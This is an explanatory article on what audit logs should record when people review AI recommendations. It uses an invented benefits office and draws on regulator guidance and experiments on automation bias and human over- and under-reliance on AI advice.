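# Audit logs and records of human oversight in AI-assisted decisions, and the problem of automation bias

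## What is recorded when a person oversees an AI-assisted decision?

In an AI-assisted decision, an AI system makes a recommendation and a person has the final say. Public agencies use such decisions to assess benefit claims, hospitals to read scans, employers to sift applicants and banks to approve loans. The person who accepts, changes or rejects the recommendation is the reviewer. Organisations employ reviewers mainly because the system will sometimes be wrong. Many also keep an audit log, a time-ordered record of events that nobody can alter afterwards and that allows someone else to reconstruct the decision. Regulators and auditors would also like to use these records to check whether the reviewer actually evaluated the recommendation.

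Take an invented benefits office. Its caseworkers review 1,000 AI recommendations a month, each one to grant or to refuse a claim.

### One claim, from application to appeal

A man whose employer has cut his hours applies for income support and declares earnings of €900 a month. The office's system also reads a payroll record, which shows €1,400 because it includes a one-off payment for untaken leave. At this point the office could store both figures, where each came from and when the system read them. If the employer corrects the payroll record a week later, the office will need a stored copy of the old figure to explain what happened next.

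The system recommends refusal on the grounds that the man earns too much. The log can record the recommendation, any confidence score, the reasons shown to the caseworker and the exact version of the model. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a proposal for software that checks AI systems against the EU AI Act, treats a log as deficient if it lacks the system's identity, the time, a reference to the input, the output, the operator's identity or any risk flags. It also flags logs that nobody can trace to a particular version of the system.

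The office has the most choice about what to record once a caseworker opens the claim. Its software could store when she opened the file, which documents she looked at, whether she contacted the employer, and what she thought of the claim before she saw the recommendation. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, suggests recording that initial view when the work is not urgent. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) says that a prior judgement makes undue deference to the system easier to detect.

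When a decision-maker refuses a claim, the most basic record would hold the outcome, the person's user name and the time. In *Automated Decision-making* (2025), Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, says the audit trail should also identify who made the final decision and under what authority. The system should store the decision-maker's reasoning on any matter of discretion or judgement. Staff may edit the letter that explains the decision so that the claimant can follow it, but no user should be able to edit the trail.

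The man appeals and sends in his payslip. A second officer spots the leave payment and reverses the refusal. SCL's *Fully automated AI decision-making systems* reports that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, expects organisations to record whether anyone asked for human intervention in a fully automated decision or contested its outcome. The benefits office needs this kind of record too. Unless it links the appeal to the original entry, it will hold a refusal in one database and a successful appeal in another, and may never learn that the recommendation was wrong. Even with the link, it will learn mostly about wrong refusals, because few people appeal when they are wrongly awarded money.

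### Names for what reviewers do

An intervention is any action by which a person changes, stops, escalates or reverses what the AI system proposed or did. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses the word broadly enough to include retraining or redesigning the system. An override is an intervention in which the reviewer decides differently from the system's recommendation.

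*ComplianceAtlas* checks separately whether a person can disregard, override and reverse an output. In the benefits office, a caseworker disregards a recommendation by setting it aside and working the claim out from the papers. She overrides it by granting a claim the system recommended refusing, and the appeals officer reverses it by undoing a refusal that has already gone out. A log with only two values, "accepted" and "overrode", can miscount these decisions. If a caseworker disregards the recommendation, spends an hour on the papers and arrives at the same refusal, the log groups her with people who accepted recommendations without checking them, even though she didn't rely on the system.

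Automation bias is the tendency to give automated output more weight than it deserves and to discount contrary information or not look for it. The EDPS notes that experiments have found it even in experienced radiologists. It produces two kinds of error. In a commission error, the reviewer follows a wrong recommendation, as the caseworker did with the leave payment. In an omission error, the reviewer misses a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, if the software normally marks files that lack a document but misses one, a caseworker who has come to depend on the marks may not notice. A later check can find a commission error because the log contains the wrong recommendation and the reviewer's acceptance of it. An omission error may leave neither a flag nor a response in the log, so an auditor has to go back to the claim itself.

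Reviewers can also reject or ignore advice that was right, which is called under-reliance. Appropriate reliance means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Gaube and colleagues rank the goals of human oversight by ambition, with appropriate reliance at the top. At the lowest level, a person only has to take over when the system fails or reaches its limits. Further up, the person detects the system's errors and decides whether to override them. At the top, person and system together outperform either one alone, which requires the person to accept good outputs as well as catch bad ones.

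Some invented figures for one month at the benefits office show how these terms fit together:

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer overrides | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation right | 880 | 20 | 900 |
| Recommendation wrong | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

The override rate, the share of all recommendations that reviewers override, is 50 in 1,000, or 5%. The error-catch rate, the share of wrong recommendations that they override, is 30 in 100, or 30%. The caseworkers over-relied on the system 70 times by accepting wrong recommendations and under-relied on it 20 times by overriding right ones. In total, 910 outcomes were right, ten more than if the caseworkers had followed every recommendation.

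The log contains only the figures in the bottom row. The 50 overrides could include 50 of the 100 wrong recommendations or only 5, which would make the error-catch rate 50% or 5%. To fill in the other rows, someone has to work out the right answer to each claim independently.

### Approving each case, or watching the system

The caseworker approves claims one at a time, and nothing reaches the claimant until she decides. Her manager reviews refusal rates, appeals and complaints every week, and can suspend the system for a whole class of claims. Gaube and colleagues call the first kind of work real-time oversight, in which someone corrects or stops single outputs before they do harm. The second is systemic oversight, in which someone watches the pattern over many cases and has changes made to the system or the work around it. A third kind, compliance oversight, enforces legal and contractual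 duties. One person can hold several of these roles. For example, a caseworker who overrides a refusal and then tells the developers that the model keeps making errors on leave payments has done both real-time and systemic work.

The two ways of working need different records. Case-by-case approval produces an entry for each claim. For the manager, the office would have to record which figures he looked at and when, what level would have worried him, and what he decided, including any decision to do nothing. Otherwise, if he didn't intervene for a month, the records wouldn't show whether there were no problems or he had never opened the dashboard.

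In practice, offices mix the two. Canada requires federal departments to complete the questionnaire in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* for their automated decision systems and to publish the answers. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* describes a model for employment insurance, where about 300,000 claims a year come up for recalculation. The model predicts whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The department can then close the "no change" files and assign its officers to the rest. Oversight of the closed files consists of random spot checks, plus a full recalculation if the claimant makes an inquiry. The department says the model is 90% accurate in identifying "no change" claims. The worst case it describes is that the model classes a claim as "no change"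 when the person is owed more money.

The EDPS warns that spot checks happen after the decision has taken effect, and that an error in a file outside the sample may never come to light. Under the UK regulator's draft guidance, spot checks are not a substitute for a reviewer. According to the law firm Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms*, a decision stays outside the UK's rules on automated decisions only if a person is meaningfully involved in that particular decision, at a point when they can still change it.

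### The machine's log and the person's record

*ComplianceAtlas* lists gaps in logging separately from gaps in human oversight. This is sensible, because the benefits office could fill in the log fields it lists (the system's identity, time, input, output, operator and risk flags) for all 1,000 recommendations and still have no evidence that anybody had read a claim, since the operator field only records whose account was open.

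The Canadian form has a similar imbalance. Employment and Social Development Canada answered "yes" when asked whether the audit trail records every recommendation or decision the system makes, and the version of the system behind each one. The department also logs overrides. But it answered "no" when asked whether the trail shows who an authorised decision-maker is. It also had no process for granting, monitoring and revoking access to the system, and no mechanism for collecting feedback from users. Someone investigating a disputed file could therefore identify which version of the system made the prediction, but could not confirm from the trail that the officer who overrode it was authorised to do so.

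ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard now in preparation, covers the logging of AI systems. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German technology association, lists three triggers for a log entry under the draft: routine operation, automated monitoring, and human oversight, meaning interventions by users or operators. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that the text had reached its final-draft stage by June 2026. An override would clearly count as an intervention, but an acceptance may not. Unless the designers log acceptances as part of routine operation, the 950 in the example might leave no log entry for the person's action, and the office would have to infer them from the absence of overrides.

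### What the records are for

People use these records while the system is running, after someone disputes a decision, and when an auditor examines the organisation. These uses differ enough that a log built for one can be nearly useless for another.

A manager supervising the system needs prompt totals and can do without the reasoning on individual claims. If refusals of part-time workers double in a week, he needs to see it that week. An appeals officer needs the full record of one claim, possibly long after the event, in a form an outsider can understand. The Commonwealth Ombudsman wants agencies to show, in non-technical terms, who made the decision, under what authority and how. Complex calculations can be left out of the letter to the claimant if they are in the audit trail and available on request.

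An auditor examines the office as a whole, so she needs records she can compare across caseworkers and months. The EDPS wants outside auditors to examine how far staff depend on the system's output, whether they see it before or after forming their own view, whether they have the time and information to intervene, and whether the organisation encourages them to disagree. An auditor can get some of this from a well-designed log, but she will mostly have to learn about workplace culture by talking to people.

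### Two refusals with the same entry

An audit log can contain the same entry whether a person checked a recommendation carefully or accepted it without checking, which is the central difficulty with using such logs as evidence of oversight. Suppose a system correctly recommends refusing two similar claims. One caseworker reads the payslips, phones the employer to confirm the claimant's regular pay, and refuses the claim. Her colleague refuses the other without opening the file. In both cases the log records a recommendation to refuse, a decision to refuse, a user name and a time. More detailed logging reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because a file can be open on a screen without anyone reading it. An override is somewhat more informative because it shows that the reviewer departed from the default, though people can override carelessly too.

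A high rate of agreement does not show whether people check a system's recommendations. Outside auditors of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS treats this figure as a reason to ask questions. It is equally consistent with officers checking every assessment and finding the system nearly always right, or with officers hardly checking at all.

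The ICO found the problem when it examined automated recruitment. Employers told it that hiring managers looked at each candidate's score on a dashboard and selected people by hand, and most employers regarded this as meaningful human involvement. The ICO concluded in *Meaningful human involvement* that these employers were in practice using the tools to make solely automated decisions. In its case study, a manager is trained to review every score. He reviews the candidates marked green, looks at some of the ambers, and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO classes the rejections of the red candidates as automated even though the manager clicks to reject each one.

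That classification has legal consequences. UK law restricts automated decisions and requires safeguards for them when three conditions hold: a system makes a decision about a person, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and no human is meaningfully involved. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM* sets out this test, and its draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), keeps it. If both refusals in the benefits office count as significant decisions, the one made without opening the file may fall under the rules while the other does not, even though the log does not distinguish them.

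According to the legal blog Data Protection Report, the ICO advised organisations in April 2019 to flag reviewers who routinely agree with an AI system and cannot demonstrate that they have genuinely assessed its output. The benefits office can count how often a caseworker agrees with the software. But if she telephoned the employer and the software had no place to record the call, she cannot use the log to show that she assessed the output.

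## How strong is the evidence that people over-rely on AI?

In controlled experiments since the 1990s, people have followed wrong advice from computers even when they had the information they needed to reject it. Experiments can establish this more readily than audit logs can, because the experimenter decides which recommendations will be wrong and knows the right answer to every case. There is much less evidence on how often people over-rely on AI in ordinary work, and the evidence is mixed on whether people with imperfect AI advice do worse than people with no AI advice.

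### Students in a flight simulator

Research on automation bias began in aviation. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had 80 students fly a simulated aircraft, some with a computer aid that monitored the instruments and recommended what to do, and some without it. Each student used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a set of gauges and a map, and pressed a button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. The researchers told the students who had the aid that it could make mistakes, but that the gauges and the map were always right.

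Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, compares students who completed eight short flights either with or without an automated aid. The flights included 100 events that required a response. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave the wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (omission errors), while students without it missed 0.18. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it 65% of the time, an average of 3.92 commission errors out of six, although the correct reading was on the same screen. Only one student made no commission errors, and 23% made all six.

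A trade magazine column, Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), argued that the result should raise alarm about cockpit design. But the students with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for those without it. They gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events where the aid worked and lost about six on the 12 where it failed. If their behavior had stayed the same, the aid would have stopped helping overall once it failed on about one event in five.

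The students also underestimated the aid, thinking on average that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. So their errors can't be explained simply by an inflated opinion of the computer, and telling people that a system makes mistakes may not be enough to make them check it.

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) and argued that much of the problem lies in how people divide their attention. When several tasks compete for their attention, people spend less time checking whatever a machine is already checking for them. A student who is busy with the joystick looks at the gauges less often because the aid is monitoring them too. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that the problem affects experts as well as novices and teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions do not prevent it.

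Inattention may not explain every error. Skitka distinguishes people who never look for other information from people who see it but discount it in favour of what the computer tells them. In the benefits office, one caseworker might accept a refusal without opening the payslip, while another opens the payslip, sees the leave payment, and assumes the system has already allowed for it. A log of opened documents could reveal the first error but would make the second look like a careful review.

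### Doctors and a failing heart-sound system

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, studied what happens when a system gets worse, whereas the flight students' aid stayed equally reliable throughout. They asked 48 people to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI system. The paper describes all 48 as physicians, though 18 were final-year medical students.

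The researchers told participants that the system had reached 96% accuracy in its developers' tests. They then made it less accurate over four blocks of ten recordings, so that its recommendations were right 90%, 60%, 50% and finally 0% of the time. In the last block, they also paired each sound with the image of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants caught 58% of the errors. Random guessing would have caught 50%. The mean and standard deviation in the paper imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 51% to 66% for the last block.

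Half of the participants had to classify each sound before they saw the recommendation, and could then revise their answer. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing, and the researchers expected it to help, but it didn't. In the last block, the group that judged first scored 52%, against 65% for the group that saw the recommendation first. The groups differed significantly in how their accuracy changed over the four blocks (p = 0.037), but for the last block alone, the published figures give an interval for the gap from about 2 points in favour of judging first to 27 points against it. This is good evidence that judging first gave no large benefit, but only weak evidence that it did harm.

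The accuracy of this group's initial answers did not decline significantly over the four blocks, so tiredness or harder recordings probably can't explain why the final answers got worse. In the last block, anyone who changed an answer to agree with the system replaced a right classification with a wrong one. A record of initial views, which the EDPS suggests keeping, would have revealed this deference but not prevented it.

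Only six of the 48 participants reported afterwards that the system had become less reliable, and the number rose to 18 when the researchers asked directly about changes. Average trust in the system fell slightly, from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale. The participants' confidence in their own classifications fell by about the same amount and started falling sooner. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that people questioned their own judgement before they questioned the AI.

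The participants had some reason to defer to the system. If a system is right 96% of the time and you are right less often, you should usually defer to it when you disagree. Their main evidence that the 96% figure no longer held was that they disagreed with the system more often, which their own mistakes could explain equally well. Whether their deference counts as automation bias depends on how much weight the system deserved given what they knew, and that isn't obvious. The flight experiment demonstrates bias more clearly, because the students knew that the gauges were always right.

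### Wrong advice from language models and imaging AI

In the summer of 2025, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues in Pakistan gave 44 doctors six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. The doctors could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, a general-purpose language model. All had taken a 20-hour course on using such models, including how to evaluate their answers. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Bihorac (2026), in *When you work with intelligent machines*, describes one of these errors. A patient had drooping eyelids, weakness that got worse through the day, and the antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease of the nerve-muscle junction. The recommendation wrongly gave the diagnosis as ALS, a fatal disease, and cited an electrical muscle test that did not appear in the case.

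*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that doctors who received model recommendations containing errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for doctors who received error-free ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors who received errors had the right leading diagnosis in 76.1% of cases, against 90.5% for the others, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6).

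Those averages cover all six cases, but only three contained planted errors. If the errors lowered scores only in those three, the adjusted loss in reasoning score on them was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT at all, so the loss was probably larger among doctors who read the bad advice.

However, the trial had no group that worked without ChatGPT. Doctors in the control group received correct answers to all six cases, so part of the gap may come from the help those answers gave them. A doctor who ignored a bad recommendation and worked the case out alone could still have scored lower than a colleague who was given the right answer. The 14 points are therefore closer to an upper limit on the harm that bad advice does compared with no advice.

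In a 2023 study reported by Bihorac, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues showed cases of acute respiratory failure to 457 clinicians in 13 US states. When the clinicians saw predictions from a systematically biased AI model, their diagnostic accuracy fell 11.3 points below their unaided level. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong recommendations also pushed accuracy below the unaided level. Compared with the Pakistani trial, these two studies are better evidence that wrong advice can leave professionals worse off than no advice.

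Some of the largest effects come from radiology. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign mammograms to the standard categories that radiologists use to grade suspicion of cancer. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting a category for each image. In fact the researchers had chosen the suggestions. They made the first ten all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

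| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

This comparison is also between right and wrong advice, so the gap includes any help the right suggestions gave. Even so, very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong, and they would be unlikely to do so badly on their own.

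This evidence does not show that people defer to a computer more than they would to a colleague. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026), a news report, describes a randomised study in which internal medicine specialists on a medical faculty read consultation advice labelled as coming from an AI or from a human specialist. They adopted the recommendations at nearly the same rate either way. If that holds more widely, some of what researchers call automation bias is the ordinary tendency to accept competent-sounding advice. The benefits office would still have a problem, but it could not count on solving it by having a second caseworker sign off on the first one's decision, since she might defer to her colleague just as readily.

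### What makes over-reliance more or less likely

Expertise helps, though studies disagree about how much. In the mammogram experiment, very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as inexperienced ones to get the right answer despite a wrong suggestion. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study of nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care doctors, who used an AI tool that diagnosed skin conditions and explained its reasoning in plain language. Wrong diagnoses influenced people with clinical training much less than they influenced others, but still had some effect. Schlicker and colleagues found no effect of experience in the heart-sound study, but only 11 of their participants were experienced physicians, so they could easily have missed an effect.

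Making outputs easy to check should help too. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more when an AI system's output is harder to verify independently. A caseworker can check a recommendation about declared earnings against a payslip in a minute, but if the system recommends refusal because a claim resembles past fraud, she may have nothing to check it against. Even when a check is easy, people still have to decide to make it. The flight students needed only to glance at a gauge, and they still followed most of the wrong instructions.

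Explanations have been a disappointing remedy for over-reliance, even though they give the reviewer something to examine. Jabbour's team showed some clinicians which areas of the chest X-ray the model had used, and a specialist quoted by MDedge noted that this did not significantly reduce the loss of accuracy. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. With language models, the explanation is part of the advice and usually well written. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes it as plausible that fluent text makes deference worse, but reports finding no study that tested this directly.

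A warning about the particular case may work better. In a second trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, and a rating and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation, which the researchers had calculated from three other language models' assessments. This group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

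The interval is wide, and because the doctors saw both kinds of cue together, the trial can't separate the cues' effects. It also doesn't show whether the doctors reasoned more carefully when the light was red or just deferred to it. If they deferred, the remedy would depend on the accuracy of the three models behind it and would do little when all three made the same mistake.

These newer trials provide less direct evidence on workload. The heart-sound participants could replay recordings as often as they liked, in a quiet room with no patients waiting. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency mainly where several tasks competed for attention, and Schlicker and colleagues expect fatigue and time pressure to make errors harder to catch. A caseworker with 20 claims to clear before lunch works in conditions closer to those of the students using a joystick than to those of the doctors listening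 to heart sounds.

The system's usual reliability also matters. The more often a system is right, the more sensible it is to rely on it, but the less practice reviewers get in spotting its errors. Dratsch's team started with ten correct suggestions because a run of right answers builds credibility, and in a workplace such a run could last for months.

### Rejecting good advice

People also reject AI advice that is right. In the mammogram experiment, even the very experienced radiologists disagreed with about 18% of the correct suggestions. In the first block of the heart-sound study, the system was right 90% of the time, while the participants, who had access to its recommendations, were right 81% of the time. They would have done better to accept every recommendation, though they could not have known that this would soon stop being true.

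In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* (Playford, Brescacin and colleagues, 2026), five cardiologists assessed 200 heart ultrasounds with and without AI support. Half of the patients had a severe narrowing of the aortic valve, and the AI identified all 100 of them. The cardiologists often missed one form of the disease when working alone, and their rate of diagnosis did not improve when they had the AI's findings. They did refer more patients for further tests, and they agreed with one another more often. One of the researchers worked for Echo IQ, which sells software of this kind, but the company is unlikely to have wanted this result.

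Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in an early trial of language models, reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and doctors without it 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided doctors. The doctors with access therefore missed most of the potential benefit, whether because they distrusted the model's answers or because they asked it poor questions. A later trial found a modest improvement from GPT-4, according to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*.

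Some of this reluctance may follow from seeing a system fail. *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, a study of diagnostic AI, summarises earlier research which found that trust fell quickly after an error and recovered slowly, and that doctors and patients tolerated fewer errors from AI than from human doctors. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. In the heart-sound study, however, trust hardly changed as the system's performance collapsed. A possible explanation is that people react strongly to errors they notice, and most participants in that study didn't notice them.

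In other cases people never consult the tool. A British trial of AI stethoscopes in general practice found no overall improvement in the detection of heart disease, and Imperial College London's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions* attributes this largely to low uptake and problems with workflow. Doctors who used the device as intended detected more disease. That comparison is weaker evidence than the trial's overall result, because doctors who chose to use the device regularly may have differed in other ways from those who didn't.

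AI support can improve results by a wide margin when people use it. HealthDay's *AI-Enabled Stethoscope Detects More Valvular Heart Disease Cases* (2026) reports on a study of 357 US patients in which primary care staff detected 92.3% of significant valve disease with an AI stethoscope, compared with 46.2% with an ordinary one.

The largest test is a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with about 106,000 women. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in January 2026, in *Interval Cancer, Sensitivity, and Specificity Comparing AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. Radiologists with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, against 73.8% when two radiologists read each scan without it, and did so without raising more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with AI support, but that difference could be due to chance.

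The Swedish study is strong evidence that a well-designed combination of radiologists and AI can outperform radiologists alone. It doesn't contradict the mammogram experiment, in which Dratsch's team measured what radiologists did when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The Swedish researchers measured the result of the whole screening programme, in which the AI was usually right and also helped decide how many radiologists should read each scan. A programme can find more cancers overall while its radiologists still miss some because the AI missed them. Similarly, the flight students gave more correct responses in total with the aid, but made far more errors when it failed.

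### From the laboratory to the workplace

In the invented benefits office, caseworkers follow 70 of the 100 wrong recommendations they see in a month. The flight students followed 65% of the wrong recommendations they saw. But a real office would be mistaken to take its error-catch rate from an experiment.

Wrong advice was far more common in most of these experiments than it would be in a system that anyone kept using. Half of the recommendations were wrong for the affected doctors in the Pakistani trials, and 30% were wrong in the main part of the mammogram experiment. Researchers include this many errors because if only one recommendation in 100 were wrong, they would need thousands of cases to observe a useful number of them. But frequent errors give participants more chances to become suspicious, so in a workplace where errors are rare, reviewers may catch a smaller share of them than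 the experiments suggest.

Decisions can improve even when people catch a smaller share of a system's errors. Suppose the benefits office improves its system so that it makes 20 wrong recommendations a month instead of 100. The caseworkers relax, and the share of errors they catch drops from 30% to 10%. They now let through 18 wrong recommendations a month instead of 70. Claimants as a group are better off, but the caseworkers contribute very little to the improvement. If the system later deteriorates, as the heart-sound system did, the office will be relying on people who have fallen out of the habit of checking.

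The planted errors may also be easier to catch than natural ones. An experimenter can put a wrong recommendation on any case. Schlicker's team, for instance, tested its recordings in advance to make the blocks about equally difficult. A real system is more likely to go wrong on unusual or ambiguous cases, where reviewers are also more likely to struggle. But some real errors are obvious to anyone with local knowledge the system lacks, such as a caseworker who knows that a particular employer pays out untaken leave every March.

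In other ways, reviewers in the workplace have advantages over participants in a laboratory. The heart-sound participants had a recording and a few facts about the patient, while a doctor in a clinic can examine the patient, order another test or ask a colleague. Her decisions have real consequences, and she may have to answer for a mistake. She may also learn from feedback if the organisation finds out which decisions were wrong and tells her.

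Evidence from real patients is scarce. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in the treatment of infectious diseases, cites an older study of electrocardiogram machines that print an automatic interpretation. When the machine wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, clinicians accepted the diagnosis about a quarter of the time. In 10% of cases, the patient received unnecessary drugs as a result. The acceptance rate is well below those of the flight students and the radiologists, possibly because clinicians had extra information at the bedside. It comes from one task and one kind of machine, so it applies no better to a benefits office than the laboratory figures do.

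A workplace needs to know how often its own reviewers catch errors, which depends on the reviewers, the cases and the way the system fails. Individual differences alone could make an average misleading. In the flight experiment, one student rejected every wrong instruction, while nearly a quarter of the group followed them all. A manager would have to deal with those two kinds of reviewer very differently.

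## What should the record of a decision contain, and how is it protected?

The record of a decision has to show what the system recommended, what the reviewer could see, what she did next and whether the decision turned out to be right. An outcome, a user name and a time are not enough for a manager to distinguish a reviewer who checks recommendations from one who accepts them all. The part-time worker's claim can serve as an example. The benefits office refused it because a one-off leave payment had raised his payroll figure to €1,400.

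### One claim, field by field

The record begins with a case number and the exact version of the model. If the model turns out to misread leave payments, the office can use the version number to find every other claim that version handled.

The log should store each input's value as well as its source, because the employer may correct the payroll record before anyone investigates.

The record needs separate fields for the model's recommendation and what the screen showed, because the two can differ. For example, the model may produce a confidence score of 0.91 while the caseworker sees only "high confidence". The record should also show whether the screen warned her that the declared and payroll figures disagreed. The office can preserve the display with little storage by saving the layout version and the values that filled it, so that someone can rebuild the screen later.

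On some claims the office may ask the caseworker for her own view before showing her the recommendation, as the EDPS suggests for work that isn't urgent. The software has to lock her answer before the recommendation appears. If she can change it afterwards, or if her list of claims is already coloured red and green, an auditor can't treat her answer as independent. The field for her answer also needs separate values for "not asked" and "left blank".

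The software can log which documents she opens and when, but it can't detect a telephone call, so she needs somewhere to enter one. The software should store separate times for opening the file, displaying the recommendation and making the decision. A total of four minutes could mean four minutes spent checking the recommendation, or four minutes reading the application and then an immediate decision.

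Here is the completed record, with invented details:

| Field | Entry | Question it helps an auditor answer |
|---|---|---|
| Case and model version | Claim 2026-04417; earnings model 3.2 | Which other claims did this version handle? |
| Input | Declared earnings €900 (application form); payroll earnings €1,400 (payroll database, 2 March 2026, 06:00) | What data did the system use? |
| Recommendation and confidence | Refuse, because earnings exceed the €1,200 limit; 0.91 | Do high scores go with right recommendations? |
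| Screen | Layout 12: "Refuse", "High confidence", payroll total; no warning that the two earnings figures differed | Could the reviewer have spotted the problem from the display? |
| Reviewer | Caseworker R17, authorised to decide income support claims | Did this person have the authority to decide? |
| Initial view | Grant; locked at 10:05:30 | Did she change her mind after seeing the recommendation? |
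| Evidence opened | Application form, before the recommendation; payroll summary, after it; no calls or requests entered | What did she check, and when? |
| Times | Opened file 10:02:10; saw recommendation 10:05:31; decided 10:06:12 | How long did she take once she had seen the recommendation? |
| Final action | Accepted; claim refused | Did she follow the system? |
| Reason | Code E2, earnings above limit; "Payroll shows 1,400" | Does the reason add anything to the system's own? |
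| Escalation | None | Did she ask anyone else to look at the claim? |
| Later outcome | Appeal allowed 21 April 2026; the leave payment is not regular earnings; right answer: grant | Was the decision right? |

The caseworker would have granted the claim, but she refused it 41 seconds after seeing the recommendation. She had some reason to change her mind, because in between she opened the payroll summary, and a payroll record is usually more reliable than a claimant's own figure. The quick refusal may therefore not be simple deference to the recommendation. However, the record contains no sign that she asked why the two figures were €500 apart. It also shows that the screen did not prompt her to ask, so an auditor might partly blame the display.

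The office's software adds an entry to this record whenever something happens, and the case number links the entries together. The outcome of the appeal is the easiest field to leave empty because it arrives seven weeks after the decision.

### Reasons for accepting and reasons for overriding

The record should explain why a reviewer accepted a recommendation as well as why they overrode one. Many designers would ask for an explanation only for overrides, since an override looks like the exception. In the benefits office, the record would then contain detail about the 30 wrong recommendations the caseworkers caught and very little about the 70 they accepted. The office also couldn't learn whether calling the employer helps, because it would know how often caseworkers called before overriding but not how often they called before accepting.

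Requiring a written reason for an override but only one click for an acceptance also makes agreeing the quicker way to clear a claim.

Recording acceptances in the same detail takes little extra work. The software can capture the times, the documents and the screen without the caseworker's help. If each reason took her 20 seconds to give, the month's 950 acceptances would take the whole team a little over five hours in total.

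She could give the reason as a code from a fixed list or in her own words. Codes are easy to count, so a manager can see at once that 12 of the month's 50 overrides were coded as wrong earnings data. But a list contains only the reasons its designers thought of. The first time the system misreads a leave payment, the nearest codes might be "wrong earnings data" and "other". The developers couldn't work out what to fix from either code, but they could from the sentence "The 1,400 includes a leave payment".

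Free text has problems too, because people paste the same phrase into every claim and write down details about a claimant's health or family that the office has no reason to keep. It also used to be slow to analyse, but a language model can now sort a thousand short notes into categories in minutes, which weakens the case for relying on codes alone.

The office could reasonably ask for both a code for the fact that decided the claim and a short note on anything the system didn't have. In the record above, "Payroll shows 1,400" only repeats the system's reason, so it isn't evidence that the caseworker checked anything. A better list for acceptances would let her choose what she compared the recommendation with: a payslip, the employer's account, or nothing beyond the screen. She has to be able to choose "nothing beyond the screen" without getting into trouble, or the office will collect false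 answers.

### Two standards, both still drafts

No published standard yet specifies what an AI system's log should contain, but two are in development. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard, covers logging in AI systems of any kind. prEN 18229-1, a draft European standard, applies that work to the EU AI Act's rules on record-keeping. Smith describes this split as deliberate, with the international committee writing the technical specification and the European committee fitting it to the regulation.

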